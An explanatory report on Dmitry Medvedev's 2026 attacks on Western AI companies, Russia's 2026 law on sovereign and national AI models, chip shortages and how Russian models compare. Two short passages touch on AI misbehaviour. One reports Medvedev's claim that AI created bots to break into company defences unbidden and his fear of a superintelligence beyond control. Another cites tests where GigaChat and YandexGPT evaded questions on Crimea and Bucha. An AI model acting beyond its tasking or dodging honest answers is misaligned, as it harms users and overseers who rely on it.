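# Dmitry Medvedev on Western AI as a threat and on Russian technological sovereignty

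## Who is Dmitry Medvedev, and what does "sovereign AI" mean in Russia?

Dmitry Medvedev is a Russian politician who served as president from 2008 to 2012 and as prime minister from 2012 to 2020. He is now chairman of United Russia, the ruling party, and deputy chairman of the Security Council, which brings together the president, the heads of the security services and the most important ministers. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he has been one of the most aggressive public voices in the Russian leadership, mostly on Telegram. In 2026 he took up artificial intelligence, arguing that Western AI companies follow their governments, help Russia's enemy and use AI to dominate poorer countries. He wants Russia to make and control its own technology, an aim that Russian officials call technological sovereignty.

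### Offices and influence

Medvedev's posts give him little direct power over AI policy. Vladimir Putin chairs the Security Council and created the post of deputy chairman for Medvedev in January 2020, when Medvedev stepped down as prime minister. The council discusses threats and prepares decisions, but only the president's decrees bind the ministries. As deputy chairman, Medvedev can raise a subject in closed meetings and speak publicly with the authority of the office, but he cannot issue regulations or fund data centres. In December 2022 Putin also made him first deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production, so he may have more practical influence over the use of AI in weapons.

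People other than Medvedev hold the main powers over AI in general. Russia adopted its first AI law in July 2026. Under the law, according to the law firm Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the president approves the national AI strategy. The government coordinates the ministries, decides on state support and determines where only Russian models may operate, while the digital ministry works on the rules. Putin had already set up a presidential commission on AI in February, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). Medvedev has some leverage through his party, United Russia, which held more than two-thirds of the seats in the State Duma, the lower house, when the chamber passed the law. But the government submitted the bill.

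As president, Medvedev courted the American technology companies he now attacks. On a tour of Silicon Valley in June 2010, he sent his first tweet from Twitter's headquarters, accepted an iPhone from Steve Jobs and secured a promise from Cisco to invest $1 billion in Russia. He was looking for partners for Skolkovo, a technology hub near Moscow. *The Kremlin*, a survey of Russian AI by the Indian think tank Gateway House, describes Skolkovo as a combination of tax haven, grant provider and start-up accelerator. Skolkovo still supports AI companies, but its founder's tone has changed. In June 2022 he told his Telegram readers that his posts were harsh because he hated the people he was writing about. He now accuses American technology companies of neocolonialism, meaning the control of formally independent countries by economic, technological or cultural means.

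Observers disagree about how much such statements reveal. Reuters has often cited diplomats who treat Medvedev's posts as a guide to hawkish thinking at the top of the Kremlin. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, sees the posts as deliberate provocations, part of a Kremlin effort to frighten Western governments out of supporting Ukraine. If that is right, his threats need not reflect any plan, but they can still have consequences. In August 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response to Medvedev's remarks.

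Some of his statements seem to have a domestic audience. *Sovereign Intelligence*, a paper by the Ukrainian advocacy organisation Ukraine Crisis Media Center, lists Medvedev among the officials who have attacked Russia's own AI models as too liberal and insufficiently patriotic, and argues that this pressure forces developers to keep adjusting them. It gives no quotation or date for Medvedev's criticism. All of these interpretations could be right about different posts, so a statement by Medvedev is weak evidence of what Russia will do about AI unless a decree, budget or statute supports it.

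### Technological sovereignty, digital sovereignty and sovereign AI

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to make or control the technologies it depends on, including chips, software and equipment. A law that the Duma passed in December 2024 names it as a goal of Russian policy, according to the notice *Принят закон о технологической политике* (2024). Digital sovereignty is state control over the data, networks and online services used in the country's territory. A government can have a good deal of digital sovereignty with little technological sovereignty, for instance if it makes every website store its data locally on servers that the country has to import.

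Sovereign AI is AI that a country builds, trains, hosts and controls itself, so that no foreign state or company can shut it off or steer it. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in October 2026 that Russia's digital sovereignty depends on creating its own AI technologies, as reported in Vedomosti's *Мишустин назвал создание технологий ИИ вопросом суверенитета* (2026). The Ukraine Crisis Media Center uses the phrase more critically, to mean a closed system under total state supervision, and compares it to "sovereign democracy", a Kremlin slogan of the 2000s. Medvedev disliked that slogan. In 2006, as first deputy prime minister, he said that attaching qualifiers to the word "democracy" left a strange aftertaste. "Sovereign AI" is likewise a phrase used by Russian officials, not one that Medvedev coined.

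These terms took on their current importance in 2022. Until then, Russian companies relied on cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Gateway House. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments cut it off from semiconductors, software and capital markets, Microsoft and Oracle suspended their operations there, and Russia lost access to Nvidia's chips. The think tank counts more than 26,000 sanctions by 2025 and more than 100,000 technology professionals who have left the country. The Russian state responded in March 2022 with tax exemptions and federal money for the IT industry. Officials could now point to real cases when they argued that foreign suppliers could cut Russia off, although the suppliers left because of a war that Russia had started.

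The most important Russian developers here are Sber and Yandex. Sber, a state-controlled bank and the country's largest lender, launched its model GigaChat in 2023. Yandex, the search company, makes the assistant Alice. According to Yandex documentation quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), Alice's training began from the weights (the learned numerical values) of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

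### The 2026 law

The bill on "sovereign" models is now law. The government submitted it on 25 June 2026, and the Duma passed it on 7 and 8 July, according to *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) from the legal news agency RAPSI. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary by the law firm SL Legal. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September, but the rules on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027, so as of December 2026 no model can hold either status.

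An earlier draft of the law covered AI in general. In June the government cut it from 21 articles to 13 and limited it to large foundation models, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). A foundation model is trained on broad data and serves as the base for many products. Under the law, it must have at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and perform many different tasks at a level comparable to human intellectual work. GigaChat and ChatGPT both fit the definition.

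A model counts as sovereign only if a Russian company develops it at every stage of its life cycle. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the company must be under Russian control, meaning that more than 50% of the votes belong to the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship. A private Russian owner is therefore enough, contrary to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's claim that the Russian Federation itself must control the company. The model must also generate its answers and store its data in data centres that are located in Russia and owned by Russian companies.

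It is less clear whether the training must happen in Russia. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center says it must, but according to the lawyers' summaries, the requirement is that the developer be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. Firm.One adds that the developer must be able to do this with its own resources, and Pepeliaev Group comments that the cycle has to be reproducible "within the national jurisdiction". On a strict reading, a developer would need enough computing power in Russia to train the model again, even if it was first trained abroad, though on a looser reading good documentation might be enough. The difference is important because Russia has trouble buying advanced chips, and the government has not yet settled the procedure for granting the status.

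A "national" model has to meet the same conditions on ownership and data centres, but it may contain foreign components, including another company's foundation model, if they have an open licence. The Russian developer must still determine and modify the model's essential characteristics, such as its structure and configurable parameters. The government will draw up the exact list of these characteristics. Goncharuk (2026) writes in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, an article in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, that a sovereign model may use only domestic components. However, the June revision that Meduza described allows sovereign models to train on non-Russian data.

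Under these definitions, Yandex can take open weights from China, develop them further, host the result in Moscow and apply for national status. This gives Yandex some of the independence that sovereignty is meant to provide, because Alibaba cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. But Yandex still depends on Alibaba to publish the next version. When the June draft appeared, Antipov's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) also classed Yandex as a candidate for national status and Sber as a candidate for sovereign status. In late November, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, predicted at least two sovereign models and probably more, according to RT's *Глава Минцифры* (2026).

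Both kinds of model must also pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A November 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include human rights, patriotism and service to the Fatherland. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko's explanation that the purpose is to give Russian AI "its own color". The Ukraine Crisis Media Center expects automated censorship, and points to tests in which GigaChat and YandexGPT, Yandex's language model, evaded questions about Crimea and about war crimes in Bucha. The models behaved this way before any such check existed. The law could add a formal penalty for answering differently, the loss of the status, but the government has yet to write the procedure.

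The status opens the way to state support and government data for training, and it may bring a protected market. The law does not ban foreign models (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*), but it lets the government name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The bill's explanatory note focuses on state information systems, though the eventual list could be longer. In banking and finance, the government needs the central bank's agreement. Systems already running on other models on 1 March 2027 can keep them until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

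Developers of sovereign and national models also get a copyright exception that other Russian developers do not. They may train on a protected work without the owner's consent if they obtained their copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available and no technical barrier restricts access to it. RAPSI mentions only the second condition, but the text of Article 10, quoted in the Linux.org.ru forum post *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026), contains both, and the summaries by SL Legal and Pepeliaev Group agree with it. These developers may therefore train on an open news site, wherever its publisher is based, but not on a paywalled article unless they have lawfully acquired a copy. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center calls this the legalisation of "large-scale appropriation of global data", which is a fair description of at least the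 rule on publicly available works.

That last point contributes to the main complaint from within the Russian industry. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, said the law would cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex, give the government excessive authority and ignore security, according to bne IntelliNews. Her first point has some support, since the Duma rejected amendments that would have made national status easier for small and medium-sized businesses to get and created state computing infrastructure for training such models. Firm.One, which advises companies on competition law, also warns that the developers of these models could face scrutiny as dominant firms.

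Much of this could still change. According to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the law a framework that the government must fill in with regulations and said deputies would have to return to its main provisions before the end of 2026.

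## What does Medvedev accuse Western AI companies of, and does the evidence bear it out?

### The speeches

Medvedev set out his case in three public appearances between August and November 2026. On 28 August, during a question session at the Festival of New Media, a participant brought up the largest AI companies. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, he replied that most were Western, that they mostly carried out their governments' policies, "willingly or unwillingly, carefully or less carefully", and that they were in essence hostile to Russia. The news site Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, also printed his next sentence: "Either they cut us off, or they provide information, including targeting data". He added that they also open many other possibilities to "our adversary". Neither outlet reported which companies he meant.

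Medvedev says the companies carry out *ustanovki*, which means guidelines or a political line and is vaguer than the "instructions" in Life.ru's summary. With the phrase "willingly or unwillingly", the claim covers a company that obeys a law, one that shares its government's opinions and one that merely sells to the army, so it is easy to support and hard to refute. His word for targeting data, *tseleukazaniya*, is more precise. It is the military term for the information that directs a weapon or its crew to a target.

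At the same event he said that Russia also uses AI for military purposes. RIA Novosti quoted him as saying, "Do we use it? Yes, we do, that is also known." State television's news site Vesti reported this admission and the accusation in the same short article, without commenting on how the two relate.

The other two appearances were at meetings of "For the Freedom of Nations!", an international movement against neocolonialism that United Russia launched in Moscow in February 2024. On 26 October he told its standing committee that the concentration of new technologies in "a limited circle of states" was seriously worsening digital inequality between the Global North and the Global South, RIA Novosti reported. He also said Western IT corporations, and now "AI corporations", were making it harder to keep chatbot users' personal data safe, according to another RIA Novosti report, and he called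 for clear rules on the use of AI.

On 16 November he went further at the movement's general assembly. He said that "neocolonialists in the person of American technology giants" had a steady interest in spreading AI because it was "their new instrument of domination" over the peoples of the Global South and East. RIA Novosti also quoted him as saying that these companies were exploiting the subject of AI to gain access to personal data. The weekly Argumenty i Fakty summarised him as saying that people everywhere were handing strategic decisions to algorithms, and that the main winners were the owners and top managers of the corporations that control digital infrastructure.

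Most of Medvedev's 2026 argument against AI corporations predates his interest in AI; he had already made it against IT corporations. In March 2023 he said that the West had monopolised key IT platforms and was blocking competitors in other countries, and he called on those countries to resist "so-called digital neocolonialism", according to TASS's *West monopolizing key IT platforms, services — senior official*. In *Colonial powers’ time is up*, Medvedev (2024) repeated the charge, accusing the West of widening the digital gap to strengthen its IT corporations' monopolies, and complained that Twitter had restricted one of his posts. The article also covered sanctions, debt, the CFA franc and British courts.

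Medvedev's August and November speeches are in tension. In August he complained that Western companies withhold AI from Russia, and in November that they are too keen to spread it elsewhere. He could reconcile the two by arguing that any country relying on a foreign supplier is exposed, whether the supplier stays or leaves, which is close to Putin's warning about a foreign off switch. But that objection to dependence would apply equally to a Chinese supplier.

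### Do the companies follow their governments?

American AI companies do have close ties to the US government. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, covering areas such as safety testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. The commitments did not require support for American foreign policy. The companies' military work would be stronger evidence for Medvedev's claim. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

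Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest counterexample. According to Semafor, it refused to let the Pentagon use its products for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, and wrote that the armed forces would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted that the government normally reserves this authority for foreign adversaries.

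Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it during its review, although a judge in California had blocked the wider ban on the company's technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Late on 27 August, less than a day before Medvedev spoke at the festival, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled the designation unlawful. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle the government to punish its critics, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. But on 3 September Pentagon Undersecretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

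Medvedev's generalisation fails in at least one important case, Anthropic's, because a government would not need to blacklist a supplier that simply carried out its policies. But the disagreement was narrow. Anthropic objected to two uses of its models, neither related to Russia, and after the ruling it said it remained focused on working with the US government on national security, according to Outlook Business. Within hours of Trump's order in February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The leading American developers are therefore willing military suppliers, though at least one has set conditions and been blacklisted for it. Medvedev's phrase "less carefully" may leave room for such disagreements, but he did not mention this one, although it had been in the news for six months.

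### Do they cut Russia off?

This accusation is largely true. OpenAI left Russia off its list of supported countries when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic and Google did the same with Claude and Gemini. In 2024 OpenAI also began blocking software developers who connected to its models from unsupported countries.

Whether the companies had a choice depends on the product. Nvidia had none, because American export controls have barred the sale of advanced chips to Russia since February 2022. A US Treasury order in effect since September 2024 forbids Americans to provide Russian customers with IT consulting, or with cloud services and support for management, design and manufacturing software. The European Union went further in October 2025, adding AI services to what European firms may not sell to the Russian government or Russian companies.

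None of these rules plainly forbade an American company from offering an ordinary Russian a chatbot in 2022. OpenAI's exclusion of Russia was therefore at least partly its own decision, though sanctions made that decision easy. Visa and Mastercard had already suspended their Russian operations, which made it hard to charge for a subscription, and a supplier risked penalties if a customer turned out to work for a sanctioned bank or arms factory. Medvedev treats the exclusion as a case of companies carrying out government policy. He is right about chips, but commercial caution explains much of the exclusion from chatbots.

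Russians can also get around the barrier. Many use ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and anyone can download the open models that Meta and other American companies have released. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that even the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency, planned to use AI technology developed by American companies. The technology was for PAUK ("spider"), a system that was supposed to combine media monitoring with restricted databases for FSB officers. Micord, the contractor in Kazan, never delivered a working system, so the documents are evidence only of what the agency wanted.

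Russia has itself cut some of its ties with Western technology companies. It blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, and a Moscow court then declared their owner, Meta, an extremist organisation. An expert quoted in Life.ru's article on the August speech said that a new Russian standard for smart devices requires the servers and AI behind them to be located in Russia. Sherman (2024), in an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded that Moscow had even less incentive than before to give up its isolationist approach to digital technology, and that it was becoming more dependent on China. Before Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, however, Medvedev said in a speech that Russia "definitely should not insulate" itself from international discussions on AI, TASS reported.

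### Do they supply targeting data to Ukraine?

Some Western technology companies do help Ukraine find targets. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, sells software that combines satellite images, drone video and other reports so that officers can find and choose targets. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022, and early in 2023 he told Reuters that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Karp had an interest in advertising his product, so he may have exaggerated Palantir's share, but Ukrainian officials confirm that their forces use the software.

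Satellite companies supply much of the data. The American firms Maxar and Planet have sold images of the war zone, and in August 2022 a Ukrainian charity bought the army access to a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE. Such images can show where a Russian unit is, but someone still has to use them to identify a target. When Trump paused intelligence sharing with Kyiv in March 2025, Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to images they received through an American government programme, which is one of the better examples of a company following its government.

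Other companies put AI into the weapons. Auterion, which has offices in the United States and Germany, agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 Pentagon-funded guidance kits that let a drone keep following a target after its operator loses the signal. The German company Helsing sells Ukraine strike drones with similar abilities. These products contribute more directly to the fighting than the information Medvedev complained about.

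Much of the targeting data comes from governments. In *The Partnership* (2025), Adam Entous of The New York Times described how American and Ukrainian officers worked together at a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany, where the Americans passed on the locations of Russian forces, calling them "points of interest" to avoid the word "targets". In that arrangement, the state used technology companies as suppliers and decided what to share.

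There is much less public evidence against the developers of large language models, which most people would think of as the "largest" AI companies. One possible link is Palantir, which has offered Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024. But American agencies' access to a model does not show that it has processed data for a Ukrainian strike. OpenAI's and Google's military contracts do not show this either. Medvedev may have evidence from Russian intelligence, but he has not presented any.

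SpaceX is harder to classify. It has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026, and its Starlink terminals connect Ukrainian drones and command posts to the internet. Starlink carries targeting data but does not produce it. Also that month, SpaceX worked with Kyiv to disconnect terminals that Russian troops had been using without permission. SpaceX has therefore helped Ukraine and cut Russia off, as Medvedev said such companies do, but it did both through satellite communications rather than Grok.

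Medvedev's admission about Russia's own military AI limits what he can object to, though it doesn't affect whether these facts, including Palantir's work for Ukraine, are true. He had already listed military technology among the fields in which Russia uses AI, according to an earlier TASS report, and in August he treated such use as normal. His remaining complaint is that the companies help Ukraine, which Russia invaded. Most Western governments would accept that description and defend the help as support for self-defence.

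Russia's military AI also depends on the companies he attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian attack drone it had examined, the V2U, used AI to find targets and ran on an Nvidia Jetson computer module. Ukraine is a party to the war, but investigators have repeatedly found American components in Russian weapons. Nvidia says it does not sell to Russia, and such parts usually arrive through intermediaries in third countries.

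### Is AI an instrument of domination?

Medvedev's remark of 26 October about concentration has the most evidence behind it. Researchers at Oxford University led by Zoe Hawkins found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those that other organisations use for AI work. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. A government in Africa or Latin America that wants advanced AI usually has to rent or download it from the United States or China, though Medvedev names only the United States.

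Scholars with no connection to Moscow have made an argument that resembles Medvedev's speech of 16 November. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego call the mass collection of personal data "data colonialism". They write that historical colonialism seized resources, built unequal relations to secure them, distributed the gains very unevenly and produced an ideology that made all this look natural. They argue that technology companies now treat human life as a resource of the same kind. People accept terms of service they cannot negotiate, platforms record what they do, and the profit goes to a few corporations, which describe the process as connection or progress.

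Michael Kwet's article *Digital Colonialism* (2019) is closer to Medvedev's version because it is specifically about American power. Kwet, who studied South Africa, argues that US companies control the software, hardware and networks that other countries rely on, which lets them extract revenue, shape what people can do online and assist American surveillance. He proposes free software and decentralised services that users control, which is very different from a state-approved model running in a data centre that the state has also approved.

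Some cases support parts of Medvedev's argument. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour for reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT less toxic. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scanned people's irises in Kenya in return for tokens until the government suspended it in August 2023. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data. US law also gives some grounds for Medvedev's concern about personal data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over data covered by a valid US warrant even if it stores the data abroad.

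None of this shows that the companies spread AI in order to dominate poorer countries. They also sell it, far more profitably, to Americans and Europeans, and the hope of revenue is enough to explain why they want customers in Nairobi or Jakarta. Couldry and Mejias's theory does not require a hostile plan, because they think that extraction follows from the business model and affects users in rich countries too. They also treat China as a second centre of data colonialism alongside the United States. Medvedev turns their criticism of how companies everywhere make money into an accusation about one country's intentions.

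The academic theory also has problems. The word "colonialism" recalls conquest, slavery and mass killing, and nobody suffers anything like that by using a search engine. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing what the two systems do, which is take resources, and not how violently they do it. That answers the charge of a false equation, but "exploitation" or "monopoly" might describe the facts just as well with less confusion. In *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), the digital anthropologist Payal Arora argues that many young people in the Global South are optimistic about digital technology and use it for their own ends, and that Western critics who see only victims overlook this. Governments there can also refuse, as India's telecoms regulator did in 2016 when it in effect banned Facebook's Free Basics, a free but limited version of the internet, and as Kenya did when it acted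 against Worldcoin.

If companies dominate people by taking their data without real consent, so do states that do the same. A 2016 Russian law requires telecoms operators to store the content of customers' calls and messages for up to six months and give the security services access to it. The 2026 AI law also requires government bodies to open data to the developers of approved models, as the Ukraine Crisis Media Center points out. Medvedev's party voted for both laws.

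## What does Medvedev want done, and can Russia do it?

### Sovereignty and leadership

Medvedev mainly wants Russia to rely on its own technology. "We need technological sovereignty and leadership in critically important areas," he told United Russia's congress on 28 June 2026. According to RIA Novosti, he added that the party's programme should support the use of AI, robots and digital platforms in the economy, because without them "there is no life today". The congress met to approve candidates for the Duma election, so this was partly a campaign promise.

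On 15 September, at Skolkovo, Medvedev called technological leadership the most important condition for strengthening Russia's sovereignty, RIA Novosti reported. He also gave a long list of technologies on which his party, United Russia, would concentrate, starting with AI and including robotics, space services and medicine, and promised to pay attention to "anything else" that might appear, according to another RIA Novosti report. On 11 November he told a meeting on the party's budget amendments that technological sovereignty remained one of the state's most important tasks and that United Russia was obliged to carry it out. RIA Novosti's report on that meeting mentions no sum of money for it.

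Medvedev uses "sovereignty" and "leadership" almost interchangeably, but they are different goals. A country with mediocre models can still be sovereign if nobody abroad can switch them off. Leadership means being ahead of the United States and China, which is far harder.

His involvement began well before these speeches. In April 2022 Putin put him in charge of a Security Council commission on technological sovereignty in critical information infrastructure, which includes the computer systems of banks, power stations and hospitals. Two weeks earlier Putin had ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in the most important of these systems by January 2025. The commission, like the council, can only make proposals.

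Medvedev has also endorsed digital sovereignty, though with less enthusiasm. On 28 August he said Russia was "forced" to build it because the media had no international regulation, according to RIA Novosti. The same day he said Russia should develop its own technology without fencing itself off from the world. Life.ru summarised this as a call to avoid an "iron curtain".

Medvedev does not use the phrase "sovereign AI" in any of these statements. He supports the aim in general terms, since he wants Russia to have its own AI and complains that foreign companies collect chatbot users' data. But he has not said whether a Russian model built on Chinese weights would satisfy him, or which tasks he would reserve for domestic models. The 2026 law deals with both questions.

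### Common rules and the fear of losing control

Medvedev also wants international rules for AI, but he doubts that states will agree on them. On 14 September he wrote on MAX, a state-backed Russian messaging service, that AI could do "colossal damage" to the enterprises it runs, for example by making aircraft collide or destroying a nuclear power station. In the passage published by Vesti, he wrote that the obvious response would be for states to agree on general principles of regulation, which would give everyone at least some chance of controlling AI's development. He expected this to fail because of "the greed of corporations and the insatiability of human passions". People could then only count on the mercy of the victor, he wrote, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that would perhaps "take pity on its parents".

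The tone is sarcastic, so it is hard to know how literally he meant it, but he had expressed the same worry in person two weeks earlier. At the festival on 28 August, he said AI had already joined up with "possible partners" and created bots to break into companies' defences, although nobody had given it that task. RIA Novosti did not report which incident he meant. He said one could imagine an apocalyptic scenario from there, and predicted both pleasant and unpleasant surprises in the coming years.

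Greed connects this fear to his attacks on Western companies. If the largest AI companies are mostly Western, as he said in August, and their greed prevents an agreement, then they are largely to blame for the danger. Some evidence supports this. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models.

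But governments have also resisted common rules, for their own reasons. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Similarly, when the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further talks on autonomous weapons, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Corporate greed does not explain Russia's vote. "Human passions" might, if Medvedev includes the ambitions of states, but he did not mention Russia's ambitions.

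In September Medvedev had wanted rules to restrain the development of AI, but by 26 October he was asking for rules to protect access to it. He told the committee of "For the Freedom of Nations!" that the movement should propose initiatives to the world for regulating the technology and for helping "countries of the world majority", a Russian term for the non-Western world, adapt to it. RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that there should be clear and transparent rules, not conditions in which "one of the sides" dictates how others may use AI. The two aims can conflict. If the United States denied most of the world access to a model that was good at hacking, that might reduce the danger he described in September, but it would also be one side dictating who may use AI.

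Technological sovereignty does little to prevent people from losing control of AI. If a Russian company trains its own model in Moscow, Americans cannot switch it off, but a superintelligence that ignored its makers would be as dangerous there as in California. The day after his post on MAX, Medvedev urged Russia to go faster in a speech at Skolkovo. According to Vesti, he said every extra year between developing a technology and using it means losing money, productivity, time and sometimes even health.

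National AI programmes could make the agreement he wants harder to reach. Each new programme adds a government with an investment to protect and a reason to suspect that its rivals are cheating. A state that sees AI as a condition of its sovereignty will also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. But national programmes could also help, because a government can only promise restraint on behalf of developers it controls, and it needs its own experts to check what others are doing. The United States and the Soviet Union owned the weapons that their arms control treaties covered. However, they could count missile silos by satellite, and it is much harder to see from outside what a data centre is training. Programmes that aim for leadership, as Medvedev's does, seem more likely to hinder an agreement than to help it. A programme that aimed only at a reliable domestic supply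 would do less harm to the chances of an agreement.

### Chips and computing power

Russia cannot make the chips that advanced AI requires. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a length in nanometres. Newer generations have smaller numbers, fit more transistors on a chip and use less power. The leading AI developers use 3-nanometre chips, according to Sokolov in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, while Russia hopes under its industrial plan to produce 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030. Russian companies have designed processors, such as Baikal and Elbrus, but they relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the most advanced ones, and TSMC stopped supplying them in 2022.

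Russian "sovereign" hardware therefore often contains foreign chips. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers presented the Delta Sprut XL, which it advertised as the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, found in its data sheet that it runs on Intel processors and has room for up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators, which do the heavy calculation in AI. Export controls ban the sale of both to Russia, and Sokolov says the chips were smuggled. A data sheet cannot show how many of them Delta has or where it got them, but Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, has admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". He says his company contributed the server's design, which fits more accelerators on a board than Western designs do.

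Some of this trade has been large. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each can hold eight Nvidia accelerators, so almost 9,000 of them may have reached Russia through this route alone.

That is still little by American standards. Elon Musk's xAI started its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia accelerator chips (GPUs). Yandex's Chervonenkis, built in 2021 and long Russia's highest entry in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, has 1,592 of an older type. Russian companies have largely stopped reporting new machines since then, perhaps to protect their suppliers, so their present capacity is uncertain and probably well above what the ranking shows. But they complain of shortages. In November 2026 the magazine Profile listed "GPU shortage" among the keywords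 of its report on remarks by Shadayev, the digital minister.

China is the obvious alternative. Kohanets reports in *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”* that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, discussed buying Chinese chips to run GigaChat when Putin visited Beijing in May 2026. Sber's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, would not give details, but he said a rival platform would struggle to replace CUDA, the Nvidia programming software that developers everywhere have used to build their models. Sber would also have to compete with Chinese developers, who want more chips than they can get. Even if the purchase went through, Russia would still depend on a foreign supplier, though a friendlier one.

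### How good are the models?

Russia has its own large models, but their makers admit that they are not the best. In an interview with Reuters before the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, Vedyakhin said that GigaChat Ultra has more than 700 billion parameters. He also said that the "sovereign" models Sber offers to build for other countries would at first be slower and "in some areas not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek". The Moscow Times covered the interview on 3 June, and Kohanets retold it for United24, a Ukrainian government outlet with an interest in emphasising the admission. But the admission is a direct quotation from Vedyakhin, who was trying to sell the models.

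Estimates of the gap differ widely. A website run by Moscow's Higher School of Economics, which hosts a government centre for monitoring AI policy, put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to Sokolov, who consulted it in December 2025. The Global AI Index, compiled by the British company Tortoise Media, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in 2024. Profile's keywords for the Shadayev report include "lag of 6–8 months", without showing whose estimate it is. Prime Minister Mishustin said in March 2026 that the generative technology in Yandex's assistant Alice had already overtaken foreign services, according to Business Magazine's *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin* (2026).

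Some of these claims may be about different things. A country can be years behind in developing models from scratch but only months behind in the models it can run, because its companies can download the latest Chinese models and adapt them. Mishustin praised Russian AI for taking account of its users' language and culture. Alice might well be better than a foreign chatbot at Russian idioms or Moscow bus routes, but that would not make it better at writing software.

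Developers in Russia often cite MERA, a set of Russian-language tests that the AI Alliance, an industry association that includes Sber and Yandex, helped to create. A good score is useful to a Russian school or call centre, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model compares with the best American ones on long and difficult tasks. Stanford's count of notable models for 2024 included none from Russia.

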